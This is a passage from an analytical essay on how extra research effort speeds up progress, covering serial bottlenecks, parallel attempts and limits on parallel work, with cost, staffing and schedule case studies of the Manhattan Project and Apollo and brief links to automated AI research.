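If serial steps take up a tenth of a project's original time, ten times the effort speeds it up by a factor of 5.3, close to the 5.6 that λ = 0.75 predicts. A hundred times the effort speeds it up by a factor of only 9.2, and no amount of effort can raise that above 10. The implied λ is therefore 0.72 for a tenfold increase in effort but 0.48 for a hundredfold increase.

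*The Novelty Bottleneck* also cites Gustafson's law as a counterpoint. More processors may not finish a calculation much sooner, but they can do a bigger one in the same time. Similarly, a research program that can't finish much sooner with more staff could use them to build something more ambitious or more reliable. Its completion date would then understate what the effort achieved, because the slower program used for comparison might have stopped at a simpler version.

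Serial steps should be easy to recognize in a program's history, because people and equipment wait for a particular test, material or building, and extra money hardly changes the completion date. Better tools can shorten the minimum time by turning some serial steps into parallel ones. Trammell notes, for example, that an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once.

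### Buying time with parallel attempts

A manager who can't tell which method will work can try several at once. Most will turn out to have been unnecessary, but the program doesn't have to wait for one to fail before starting the next. If each approach independently has a 30% chance of meeting the deadline, three approaches give a 66% chance that at least one succeeds in time, and five give an 83% chance. The second approach adds 21 percentage points, while the fifth adds only seven.

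To turn these chances into speeds, suppose an attempt takes two years, and the program starts a new round with the same odds whenever every attempt fails. Trying one approach at a time then takes 6.7 years on average. Trying three at a time takes 3.0 years, five takes 2.4 and ten takes just under 2.1. The implied λ is 0.71 for three approaches, 0.63 for five and 0.51 for ten. Even a thousand approaches at a time would take two years, because each attempt takes that long.

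Running approaches in parallel speeds up research more when each one is less likely to work. If the chance is 5% instead of 30%, ten approaches at once are eight times as fast as one, and the implied λ is 0.90. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) likewise found that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when a single one is less likely to succeed and when the benefits of success are larger. It also found higher profits from running some approaches side by side and holding others back until the first results are in.

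The arithmetic assumes that the approaches fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on the same untested principle, which has a 50% chance of being right, and that each has a 60% chance of success if it is. A single approach still has a 30% chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is only 47% with three approaches and just under 50% with five, because they all fail if the principle is wrong. Diversity among the approaches therefore matters more than their number.

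Work on the Air Force by the American research organization RAND had suggested that running parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages might be the most efficient way to develop a new system. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), a study for RAND, used a mathematical model to work out how many to run. Suppose each project costs 1 unit in its early stage and 10 in its later stage. Carrying one project through to the end costs 11 units, and carrying five costs 55. If the early stage reveals which project is best, a program can start all five and finish only that one for 15 units. Nelson considered this strategy most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance sought was large, as it usually is in a crash program.

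A program that follows this logic should start several competing approaches, drop most of them early and look wasteful in hindsight. If there isn't time to wait for the early results, it should carry more than one approach into the expensive stage, as the Manhattan Project did with its routes to bomb material. In either case, going faster requires doing some work that is later discarded.

Under the standard formula, halving the time to reach a fixed goal takes 26% more total work if λ is 0.75, twice as much if it is 0.5 and five times as much if it is 0.3. Records of how much more companies put into projects to finish them sooner could therefore provide another estimate of λ, if the companies counted work and not just spending.

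### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell's model, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, combines the limits from serial steps and coordination. It has a second input besides research effort, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. This is whatever allows people or AI systems to divide research, carry it out side by side and put the results together again. The scarcer of the two inputs sets the pace. If P stands for the largest research effort that the available methods can usefully employ, one way to add this to the standard formula is:

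(dA/dt)/A = α × min(S, P)^λ × A^(−β)

As long as research effort (S) is below the ceiling (P), progress follows the research production function, in which speed grows with effort raised to a constant power λ. Once S exceeds P, additional researchers add nothing until P rises. If the ceiling is 20 times a field's original effort and λ is 0.75, ten times the effort makes progress 5.6 times as fast. Twenty times the effort makes it 9.5 times as fast, and so does a hundred times.

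Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, data from decades of slow growth would fit a constant λ well and would not reveal a ceiling. In a crash program, S may overtake P, since new ways of organizing research may take longer to develop than a budget takes to approve. But a program can also raise P by developing better management methods or testing equipment, so the ceiling may be much higher by the program's last year.

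For automated AI research, where better technology itself enlarges the research effort, Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. P grows at least as fast as the research effort. The ceiling doesn't bind, and the standard result holds.
2. P grows more slowly than the research effort but fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research. Progress still accelerates without limit, but less quickly.
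3. P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, useful research effort (P) has to double about 0.72 times for each doubling of technology to keep progress at a constant rate. The automated workforce doubles once for each doubling of technology. If P also doubles at least once in that time, progress accelerates at the standard pace. If P doubles between 0.72 times and once, progress accelerates more slowly, and if P doubles fewer than 0.72 times, the growth rate falls. On this view, an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

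Trammell acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied how fast P grows, which also makes the model hard to test against history. A program could have disappointed because it ran into the ceiling or because λ was low. To tell which, a historian would need evidence that the program had more people than it could use, such as groups with nothing to do or a late expansion that made no difference to the schedule.

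### The same speed-up at ten, different ones at a hundred

A note to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a logarithmic alternative in which the speed-up has no fixed ceiling. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's chosen elasticity, and ignoring depletion, multiplying effort by k gives a speed-up of 1 + 0.75 ln(k), so each tenfold increase in effort adds about 1.7 to the speed-up.

The table compares these patterns. Each cell gives the speed-up, with the implied λ in brackets.

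| Pattern | 10 times the effort | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant λ of 0.75 | 5.6 (0.75) | 32 (0.75) | 178 (0.75) |
| Logarithmic | 2.7 (0.44) | 4.5 (0.32) | 6.2 (0.26) |
| Ten researchers at first, choosing at random among 100 problems | 6.6 (0.82) | 10.5 (0.51) | 10.5 (0.34) |
| A tenth of the time in serial steps | 5.3 (0.72) | 9.2 (0.48) | 9.9 (0.33) |
| Parallel attempts with a 30% chance each | 3.2 (0.51) | 3.3 (0.26) | 3.3 (0.17) |
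| Ceiling at 20 times the original effort | 5.6 (0.75) | 9.5 (0.49) | 9.5 (0.33) |

The ceilings depend on each example's numbers, and a field with 10,000 open problems or very few serial steps would reach its limit much later. A program with ten times the effort that went about five and a half times as fast would fit a constant λ, a moderate share of serial steps or a ceiling it had not yet reached. That result would count against the logarithmic version, under which a goal 20 years away would take 7.3 years instead of 3.6. At a hundred times the effort, the predicted speedup under a constant λ is at least three times as large as under any of the others.

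A low implied λ from a very large program could therefore mean either that returns were poor from the start, or that they were good up to some point and the program went far past it. Comparing two programs of different sizes in similar fields would help to tell these apart, as would studying one program that grew in stages. If the implied λ fell steadily as k rose, a constant λ would be the wrong model, and a λ estimated from a tenfold surge would be too high for a thousandfold one.

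## What did the Manhattan Project put in, and what did it get?

The Manhattan Project raised research effort far more than tenfold on any measure. For an increase that large, a constant λ, serial steps and a ceiling on useful effort predict very different speeds. The project also had a single goal, and the date it was achieved is clear. The US Army exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, six and a half years after physicists learned that uranium atoms can split.

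A bomb needs several kilograms of a material in which each splitting atom sets off others. The two candidates were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes very large plants. Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a nuclear reactor, and nobody had a working reactor until December 1942. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, while the July test and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

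### Spending and staff

The US government spent almost nothing at first. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account released days after Hiroshima, reports that the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials in February 1940. Nearly half was still unspent when the first research contract, worth $40,000, began that November. A year later the government had approved sixteen projects for a total of about $300,000.

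Officials announced an "all out" effort on December 6, 1941. Twelve days later, according to the Nuclear Museum, they allocated $400,000 to the physicist Ernest Lawrence alone, more than the total for all projects approved up to November. The Army took over construction in 1942. The figures from that year on come from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, which a reader quotes in the comments on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

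| Year | US government spending | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | None | University physicists study fission |
| 1940 | $46,000 granted | First research contract, in November |
| 1941 | About $300,000 approved by November | Sixteen research projects |
| 1942 | $16 million, from August on | First chain reaction, in December |
| 1943 | $345 million | Los Alamos opens and plant construction begins |
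| 1944 | $939 million | Staff peak at 125,310, in June |
| 1945 | $610 million | First test, in July |
| 1946 | $281 million | Staff numbers fall for most of the year |

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) compares this with an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. At its peak, the project took about 0.4% of US GDP and 1% of federal spending. A note to these percentages gives 1946 as the peak year, but the monthly accounts clearly show that it was 1944.

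The peak staff figure understates how many people took part, because turnover was high. In an average month, about 20% of workers left the Hanford construction site in Washington State, and about 17% left Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Wellerstein estimates that the project employed roughly half a million people before the war ended. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand at most.

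Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to the sites that produced material for the bombs. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) breaks down spending up to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, where three plants separated uranium-235, took 63%, and Hanford, which made plutonium, took 21%. Los Alamos received 4%, and a separate budget line for research and development another 4%. Nearly three quarters of all spending was on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off costs. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists had been essential to making the bomb but could not have made it alone.

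### How large was the input factor?

The input factor, k, depends mainly on how much of the Manhattan Project counts as research. Los Alamos, Clinton Laboratories (the research center at Oak Ridge) and the spending listed as research and development together came to $171 million by the end of 1945, or about $43 million a year. This was 9% of the project's total cost. Two thirds of the $171 million went to plant, and the remaining $58 million went to operating costs, about $15 million a year.

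Los Alamos had about 2,000 people and 43% of the research money. If the other laboratories spent about as much per person, the total research staff was roughly 4,600, including technicians and clerks. The $300,000 approved by November 1941 would have paid for about 75 people, assuming $4,000 per person.

| Measure | Before the surge | During the surge | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending, peak year | $0.3 million | $939 million | 3,100 |
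| All spending, yearly average up to the first test | $0.3 million | $474 million | 1,600 |
| Research spending, yearly average for 1942–45 | $0.3 million | $43 million | 140 |
| Research operating costs, yearly average for 1942–45 | $0.3 million | $15 million | 50 |
| Research staff, rough estimate | 75 | 4,600 | 60 |

In the research production function, S measures research work, so the last three rows are closer to S. But they leave out a lot of research, because engineers at the Oak Ridge and Hanford plants had to invent much of the equipment they installed, and their pay is counted in the plant budgets. Including these engineers could raise k to several hundred.

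The starting figure is also too low, because universities paid many of the physicists who worked on fission in 1941. If the universities contributed as much as the government, every value of k in the table halves. The choice of starting year matters even more. Spending in 1944 was 20,000 times the $46,000 granted in 1940. k is not well defined for a field that has barely begun, which is a serious weakness of this episode as a test.

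Higher pay also accounts for part of the increase. According to the official personnel history by the Manhattan District, the Army unit in charge, academic scientists probably received the largest raises of anyone on the project. The District's managers thought many of the salary demands were unjustified but met them because the project could not succeed without these scientists.

Los Alamos was short of scientists despite its funding. Recruiting was extremely difficult, according to *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory, because most candidates already had important war work and secrecy rules limited what recruiters could tell them. The laboratory still lacked physicists in 1944, so its research effort could not have grown in proportion to a larger budget.

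### How the program bought time

In May 1942 James Conant, one of the two scientists in charge of the government's uranium work, counted five methods that seemed about equally likely to succeed. Three separated uranium-235, using centrifuges, diffusion through porous barriers or electromagnets. The other two made plutonium, in reactors containing graphite or heavy water. Smyth reports that taking all five to the production stage would have meant committing $500 million. But Conant's group feared that dropping any one might cause a serious delay.

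By December the program had cut work on the centrifuge back to limited research. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, explained that the program's leaders had hoped to be down to one or two methods by then but still thought it unsafe to go below three. Diffusion seemed to have the best overall chance, graphite reactors might produce results earliest, and a small electromagnetic plant could supply the first samples for physical measurements. The program also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite failed, but hardly used their output during the war.

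The project thus continued to pursue parallel attempts even at the expensive stage. More than half the money turned out to be unnecessary for the first explosion. By the end of 1945 the three uranium separation plants had cost $1.0 billion, while Hanford, which supplied the plutonium for the July test, had cost $390 million. But nobody could have known this in advance, and in the summer of 1944 plutonium looked more likely to fail than uranium.

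The program also began building plants before the research behind them was complete. In December 1942, Bush's committee decided to start designing and building the full diffusion plant, with 4,600 stages, without waiting for a ten-stage pilot plant that was still under construction and due to be finished in mid-1943. Nobody had yet seen uranium-235 or plutonium explode. Physicists put the probability that uranium-235 would work at 95% or better, but were less sure about plutonium.

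Weapon design overlapped with production in the same way. The first scientists reached Los Alamos in the spring of 1943, about two years before there was enough material for a bomb. The theory was already clear in outline by then, according to *Los Alamos*. The first explosion came 28 months after the scientists arrived.

Wartime powers helped the Manhattan Project get workers faster. The Manhattan District was the first to use a new priority system under which the government's employment service sent it suitable workers before offering them any other job. Employers lent it electricians for ninety days. When machinists and toolmakers ran short, officials forced other war industries to release theirs, even when the employers protested.

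The hardest change of plan came in 1944. Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. But plutonium from a reactor gives off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction would have started before the pieces came together, and the bomb would have fizzled. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it inward. This was much faster than the gun but much harder to design.

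In August 1944 Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around this problem. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history, describes how Conant transferred scientists there from other parts of the project that fall. An implosion bomb worked less than a year after the reorganization. Work on the uranium gun continued in the meantime, so the failure of one design did not stop the program. A smaller project might not have had a second material to use or trained people to transfer.

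### What money did not shorten

The program could build several plants at the same time, but the steps toward a plutonium bomb had to happen in order. Physicists first had to show that a chain reaction was possible, which they did in December 1942. Engineers then had to build reactors, run them for months, extract the plutonium chemically and deliver enough of it for a bomb. Los Alamos could discover the stray-neutron problem only after a reactor had made some plutonium to measure. Even with nearly unlimited funds, the first explosion came 31 months after the first chain reaction.

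The bomb could not be tested on a smaller scale first, because the material does not explode at all below a certain critical mass. A government therefore had to pay for a factory to make the material before it could find out whether the bomb worked. Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), which studied whether a uranium bomb was feasible, called the lack of a small-scale test an outstanding difficulty of the scheme.

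By mid-1944 the project was spending about $100 million a month and its buildings were in place, but unsolved technical problems at each main plant were holding up the bomb. The electromagnetic plant kept breaking down. The diffusion plant had no satisfactory barrier, the part that separates the uranium isotopes, and might have ended up useless. Hanford was short of the sealed uranium slugs that fueled its reactors. Gosling writes that even with enough material, there was no guarantee that Los Alamos could produce a weapon in time.

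The date of the gun bomb then depended on uranium production. In a memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that he expected the first one around August 1, 1945, and saw no need to test the design beforehand. He expected the second only by the end of the year. He also reported that an implosion bomb would not be ready by late spring, as had been hoped, because of scientific difficulties that his staff had not yet solved.

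More separation plants would have produced uranium faster, but only if construction had begun a year or more earlier. Early spending could therefore shorten the schedule, but spending did much less once the plants were running. The MAUD Committee had warned in 1941 that any considerable delay in starting would delay the weapon by the same amount.

### How good were the forecasts?

Planners predicted the date much better than the cost. In the summer of 1941 the MAUD Committee reported that material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, and estimated that a separation plant would cost £5 million. In November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences (1941) expected a significant number of bombs within three or four years if the country made every possible effort. It estimated the cost at $80 million to $130 million, most of it for separating uranium. In March 1942 Bush hoped to finish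 in 1944.

Bush's December 1942 report rated the chance of producing about one bomb a month as extremely small before June 1944, somewhat better before January 1945, and good by the middle of 1945. The first test took place about two weeks after that last date.

The same report put the whole cost at around $400 million, but the Army had spent $1.7 billion by the end of July 1945. Bush's committee had expected construction to cost $150 million for the diffusion plant, $100 million for the reactors and $10 million for a small electromagnetic plant. The diffusion plant cost three times its estimate, and Hanford, where the reactors were built, cost 3.4 times its estimate. The electromagnetic plant, which planners had already expected to enlarge, cost thirty times its estimate.

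Some of the overrun came from new scientific results. During the second half of 1942, the estimated amount of material needed for an efficient bomb rose from 5–10 kilograms to about 25, so producing one bomb a month required much larger plants. Groves's organization responded to setbacks like this by spending more, and the schedule slipped comparatively little. This is consistent with strongly diminishing returns to speed but does not measure them, because part of the extra money made up for an estimate that had been too low.

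The forecasts also assumed a crash program from the start, so they are good evidence of how long the job would take with every possible effort, but not of how long it would have taken at the 1941 pace.

### The other bomb programs

Germany comes closest to a comparison group. Its scientists discovered fission, and in December 1942 the Americans feared that Germany might be as much as a year ahead. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010) reports that the Germans were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. Wellerstein attributes this to the lack of an industrial program, which he considers much more important than any gaps in the Germans' understanding of chain reactions. The German case shows that several years of modest research were not enough to produce a weapon, but it doesn't show how many years would have been enough.

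Britain had the ideas first but lacked the resources to build the plants during the war. Its scientists did not pursue plutonium, because they wanted to concentrate their limited manpower on uranium-235. The government accepted American leadership, and British scientists joined the project's laboratories. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952. Its program was much smaller than the American one and took nearly six years, despite what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos.

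The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after its government had made the work a top priority. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the project, close to the American total. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. Soviet planners also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, so they did not need to hedge against failure of the basic principle.

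Even with these advantages, the Soviet program took slightly longer than the three years and seven months between the American decision and the first test. This suggests that mining uranium, building reactors and accumulating plutonium take at least several years, however well the designers understand the bomb. The evidence is weak, because the Soviet economy was recovering from an invasion and short of uranium ore.

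### When would the first bomb have come otherwise?

Historians rarely say when the bomb would have been built without the project. At the time, Bush came closest to giving a date when he warned in December 1942 that without the recommended program it might be "many years" before anyone understood the subject's full potential. The later programs provide some known dates for comparison. The table counts from the decision of December 1941, so the actual time is 3.6 years. The last two dates in the table are illustrations.

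| First bomb without the project | Basis | Wait | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1949 | The actual Soviet test | 7.7 years | 2.1 |
| August 1951 | The Soviet test, if intelligence saved two years | 9.7 years | 2.7 |
| October 1952 | The actual British test | 10.8 years | 3.0 |
| January 1960 | A slow start after the war, with no example to copy | 18.1 years | 5.0 |
| January 1970 | Decades of mainly civilian reactor research first | 28.1 years | 7.8 |

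Counting from September 1942 instead, when Groves took charge, would raise the first speed-up to 2.5 and the one for 1960 to 6.1.

The dates of the Soviet and British tests are probably too early as estimates of when a first bomb would have come without the Manhattan Project. Both countries drew on American results, and both knew that the bomb worked. Without Hiroshima, a government recovering from a world war might have put off such an expensive gamble for years. But British scientists had concluded before the surge began that a bomb was feasible, and the MAUD Committee expected that no nation would risk being without one, even if the war ended first. A first bomb in the 1950s therefore seems most likely, which means the project sped up the work by a factor of about 2 to 5.

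Even that range isn't quite the right input for the formula, because it compares one crash program with another that starts later, while the formula compares a surge with effort that stays on its old path. At the 1941 rate of $300,000 a year, paying for Hanford alone would have taken 1,300 years, so no country would have built a bomb at that level of effort. The date of a bomb without the Manhattan Project would depend mostly on when some government decided to pay for factories. That decision is political, and we can learn little from it about the productivity of scientists.

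The American decision also depended on the research. It followed British calculations, in the MAUD report, that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, in a bomb that existing aircraft could carry. Gosling describes the report as a turning point for American officials. The war made the work urgent, but the goal also looked closer than it had a year before. Some of the speed after 1941 therefore came from a better starting position rather than from the extra effort.

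### Explosive energy per kilogram and per dollar

One measure of the project's output is the power of explosives for their weight. Grace (2015), *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate since gunpowder. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend give more than 3,000 years.

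Taken literally, 7,000 years of progress in less than four years is a nearly 2,000-fold speed-up, which is larger than the increase in research spending. But the jump is that large because splitting nuclei releases vastly more energy than rearranging atoms in a chemical explosive. Research effort could have affected when the project finished, but a slower program would have found the same gap in energy.

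By contrast, rough estimates from AI Impacts show no clear gain in explosive energy per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while each additional atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs built by then raises the figure to $111,000. The TNT price excludes the bomb casing.

The cost advantage of nuclear weapons came later, from repeated production. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* finds that the wartime bombs were roughly competitive in cost with firebombing cities, even with development costs included. By 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred nuclear weapons, nuclear bombing cost about a tenth as much as firebombing.

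## What did Apollo put in, and what did it get?

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing an astronaut on the Moon before the end of the decade. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) and its contractors already had 18,400 scientists and engineers at work. Unlike the bomb program, Apollo grew out of a working agency, so its input factor is much smaller and easier to estimate.

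### Money and staff

The appropriations and staff numbers up to 1968 come from Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt's *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (1976). Apollo's budget up to 1969 comes from American Spacecraft's *Appendix H*. Later budgets are rounded. The last column includes civil servants and contractors' employees.

| Fiscal year | NASA ($ million) | Apollo ($ million) | Civil servants | Contractor staff | Scientists and engineers |
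|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 524 | 0.1 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 10,800 |
| 1961 | 964 | 1 | 17,500 | 57,500 | 18,400 |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 160 | 23,700 | 115,500 | 33,200 |
| 1963 | 3,674 | 617 | 29,900 | 218,400 | 59,200 |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 2,230 | 32,500 | 347,100 | 81,200 |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 2,615 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 86,100 |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 2,967 | 36,000 | 360,000 | 91,700 |
| 1967 | 4,968 | 2,916 | 36,200 | 272,900 | 79,300 |
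| 1968 | 4,589 | 2,556 | 35,000 | 211,200 | 65,100 |
| 1969 | 4,000 | 2,025 | – | – | – |
| 1970 | 3,700 | 1,690 | – | – | – |
| 1971 | 3,300 | 910 | 28,000 | 122,000 | – |
| 1972 | 3,300 | 600 | – | – | – |
| 1973 | 3,400 | 80 | – | – | – |

Apollo cost $19.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Spending peaked in 1966 at $3.0 billion, which was 2.2% of federal spending and about 0.4% of GDP. The Manhattan Project peaked at the same share of GDP. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives a total of $25.8 billion because it adds ground facilities, salaries and overhead. In 1961, James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the decade, estimated that Apollo would cost around $20 billion, so it kept far closer to its estimate than the Manhattan Project did.

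Between June 1961 and the peak, the number of scientists and engineers rose 5.0-fold, total staff 5.5-fold and appropriations 5.4-fold. Apollo's own budget rose 3,000-fold, but only because in 1961 it paid only for studies, while other parts of NASA's budget paid for the rockets. A factor of about five is therefore a reasonable figure for the increase in inputs at the peak. The average from 1962 to 1968 was just under four.

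Even five may be too high. NASA was growing fast before Kennedy's speech, and the number of its scientists and engineers rose by 70% in the year to June 1961. The group that managed the spacecraft had 35 scientists and engineers in October 1958 and 354 by June 1961, according to American Spacecraft's *Appendix E*. In the two years after the speech it grew only about fourfold, to 1,514. Many of NASA's people had already worked on rockets or aircraft. The agency absorbed about 8,000 employees of the government's aeronautics laboratories and about 5,000 from the Army team led by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, and it gave most of its contracts to companies that built aircraft and missiles. The increase in effort was therefore smaller for American rocketry as a whole than for NASA.

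On the other hand, NASA's growth might have stopped without Apollo. President Eisenhower's budget office had rejected NASA's proposals for human spaceflight beyond Mercury, the program that put the first Americans in space. As late as the spring of 1961, budget officials approved a request for only $29.5 million for Apollo the following year. Congress eventually provided $160 million, as Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5* records.

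There is little sign that rising prices used up the money. Appropriations per scientist or engineer rose 8%, from about $52,000 in 1961 to $56,000 in 1966, roughly in line with consumer prices. These sums also paid for hardware, so salaries could have risen faster, but the figures don't suggest the severe shortage of scientists and engineers that Goolsbee's estimates would imply for a fivefold increase in spending.

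### Research, hardware and a head start

NASA classed about 80% of its appropriations in its first decade as research and development, which included building and launching rockets as well as designing them. Only 21% to 26% of the workforce were scientists and engineers. The Planetary Society counts $9.4 billion for rockets and $8.1 billion for spacecraft. Most of the rocket money went to the Saturn V, which sent astronauts to the Moon. The rocket total also includes a separate line of $880 million for engine development.

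Yearly spending gives a better idea of when the research took place. Engine development cost about $166 million a year in 1964 and 1965 but only $19 million in 1968, when NASA was still spending $1.0 billion a year on the Saturn V. Spending on new construction peaked even earlier, at $776 million in 1963, and had fallen to $60 million by 1966. By the time astronauts reached the Moon, most of the money went to production and operations.

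Some of the slowest research had begun well before 1961. The Saturn V's first stage used five F-1 engines, each with about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The F-1 grew out of an Air Force project of the mid-1950s, and NASA signed a development contract for it in January 1959. A prototype combustion chamber reached full thrust in April 1961, a month before Kennedy's speech. Von Braun's team had started the Saturn family of rockets in 1958, and the first one flew five months after the speech. NASA had ordered the hydrogen-burning J-2 engine for the upper stages in 1960. If we measure the speed-up from May 1961, we credit Apollo with several years of work done before then.

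Hard problems remained despite the head start. In June 1962, unstable combustion destroyed an F-1 engine during a test. Engineers had no theory good enough to predict which designs would be stable, so they set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the disturbance died away. They needed about 2,000 full-scale tests and did not have a reliable design until 1965. More test stands and engineers could speed up this kind of trial and error, but each redesign still had to wait for the results of the one before.

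### How NASA met the deadline

NASA had three main ways to reach the Moon. It could send one spacecraft straight there, which would have required a rocket far larger than the Saturn V. It could use several launches and assemble the spacecraft in Earth orbit. Or it could use lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which two astronauts would descend in a small lander while the main craft circled the Moon with the fuel and heat shield for the trip home. Because the lander didn't have to carry these down to the surface and back up, the whole mission could fit on one Saturn V.

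NASA took more than a year to decide on lunar-orbit rendezvous, which it chose in July 1962. Many engineers thought it reckless to depend on two craft meeting so far from Earth. The plan meant NASA did not have to develop a larger rocket, but the company that built the lander could not start serious work until NASA had decided. The lander was later one of the last parts to be ready.

Once NASA had settled the design, separate companies could develop the components at the same time. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V, North American the second stage and the main spacecraft, Douglas the third stage, and Grumman the lander. Meanwhile, astronauts practiced rendezvous and docking in Earth orbit in a smaller program, Gemini, which cost $1.3 billion. Its crewed flights ended in 1966, before Apollo's began.

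Apollo mostly chose one design for each component and developed the components in parallel, whereas the Manhattan Project had pursued competing methods. This reduced duplication, but every component had to work and fit with the others. Exceptions included the lander's descent engine, for which two companies worked on rival designs until early 1965.

Coordination became a large job in itself. In 1960 NASA decided to keep enough engineers of its own to write specifications and supervise contractors, and by 1965 it had one civil servant for every eleven contractor employees. Van Nimmen and colleagues report that switching from in-house research to contracting seriously overloaded NASA's administration. NASA required its engineers to tell everyone affected before changing any critical system, and it documented technical decisions so that others could trace them.

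Apollo needed more than money and staff to get on schedule. In September 1963, George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, asked two experienced NASA engineers to review the program. They put the chance of a landing before 1970 at about one in ten and thought late 1971 more likely. Two months later Mueller ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first flight of the Saturn V would use all its stages and carry a spacecraft. Rocket engineers normally flew a new first stage with dummy stages on top, and added working upper stages on later flights.

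The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. On the second flight, in April 1968, two engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA still put astronauts on the third flight and sent them around the Moon that December. All-up testing relied on extensive ground tests, including firings of complete stages at a Mississippi site that cost NASA $266 million. If the reviewers' forecast was right, all-up testing and the reorganization around it saved up to two years without increasing k. In Trammell's terms, better methods raised the limit on how much work the program could do in parallel.

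On January 27, 1967, a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had planned to launch them about a month later, on the first crewed Apollo flight. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, and the first crewed flight took place in October 1968, about 20 months late. The fire probably delayed the moon landing by less, because the Saturn V and the lander were also behind schedule, and work on both continued while engineers rebuilt the main spacecraft. The lander did not carry a crew until March 1969.

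The last steps had to happen in order. Between October 1968 and July 1969, NASA flew the spacecraft in Earth orbit, sent it around the Moon, tested the lander in Earth orbit, rehearsed the descent above the Moon and then landed. By June 1968 the number of scientists and engineers had already fallen 29% from its peak, so a shortage of people did not set the pace of these flights.

### When would the landing have happened otherwise?

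The landing on July 20, 1969, came eight years and two months after Kennedy's speech. NASA's ten-year plan of December 1959 had scheduled a landing for sometime after 1970. A year later, a panel of White House science advisers suggested about 1975, at a cost of $26 billion to $38 billion beyond that of an earlier program to fly around the Moon. A landing in mid-1975 would have come 14 years after the speech, so by that comparison Apollo was 1.7 times as fast.

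But the panel's landing would have cost at least as much as Apollo did, so its date is for a slower program of similar size and doesn't forecast what NASA would have done at its 1961 level of effort. A NASA group led by George Low was more optimistic. In February 1961, it thought a landing was possible between 1968 and 1971, given enough money. By that estimate, Apollo brought almost no speed-up over existing plans. Eisenhower had declined to fund any of these plans, however, so without Kennedy's decision the landing might have waited for decades. If it had come in 2000, the speed-up would be 4.7. As with the bomb, the counterfactual date depends mostly on when a government would have agreed to pay.

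The Soviet program does not establish that date either. The Soviet Union led early, launching the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in April 1961, but its government did not approve a crewed Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Design organizations competed for the work and for money. The N1 Moon rocket had 30 engines in its first stage, and engineers never tested the complete stage on the ground before flying it. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and the government abandoned the rocket in 1974.

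The N1, like the Saturn V, was tested all-up, but without the ground tests that made this reasonable for the Saturn V. Its failures are therefore better evidence about methods than about the returns to effort. The Soviet landing program was also a response to Apollo, and Soviet leaders might never have approved it without an American program to beat.

Artemis, the current American program to return astronauts to the Moon, is a rough comparison at a lower level of effort. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* projects that Artemis will have spent about $105 billion by a first landing in 2028, eleven years after its start, while Apollo had spent about $290 billion by its first landing, both in 2025 dollars. Apollo spent three to four times as much per year and finished in about three quarters of the time. This apparently poor return on effort may understate what Apollo's extra spending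 achieved, because Artemis began with half a century of additional technology and the knowledge that a landing was possible, and its landing date is still a projection.

### Did rockets improve faster?

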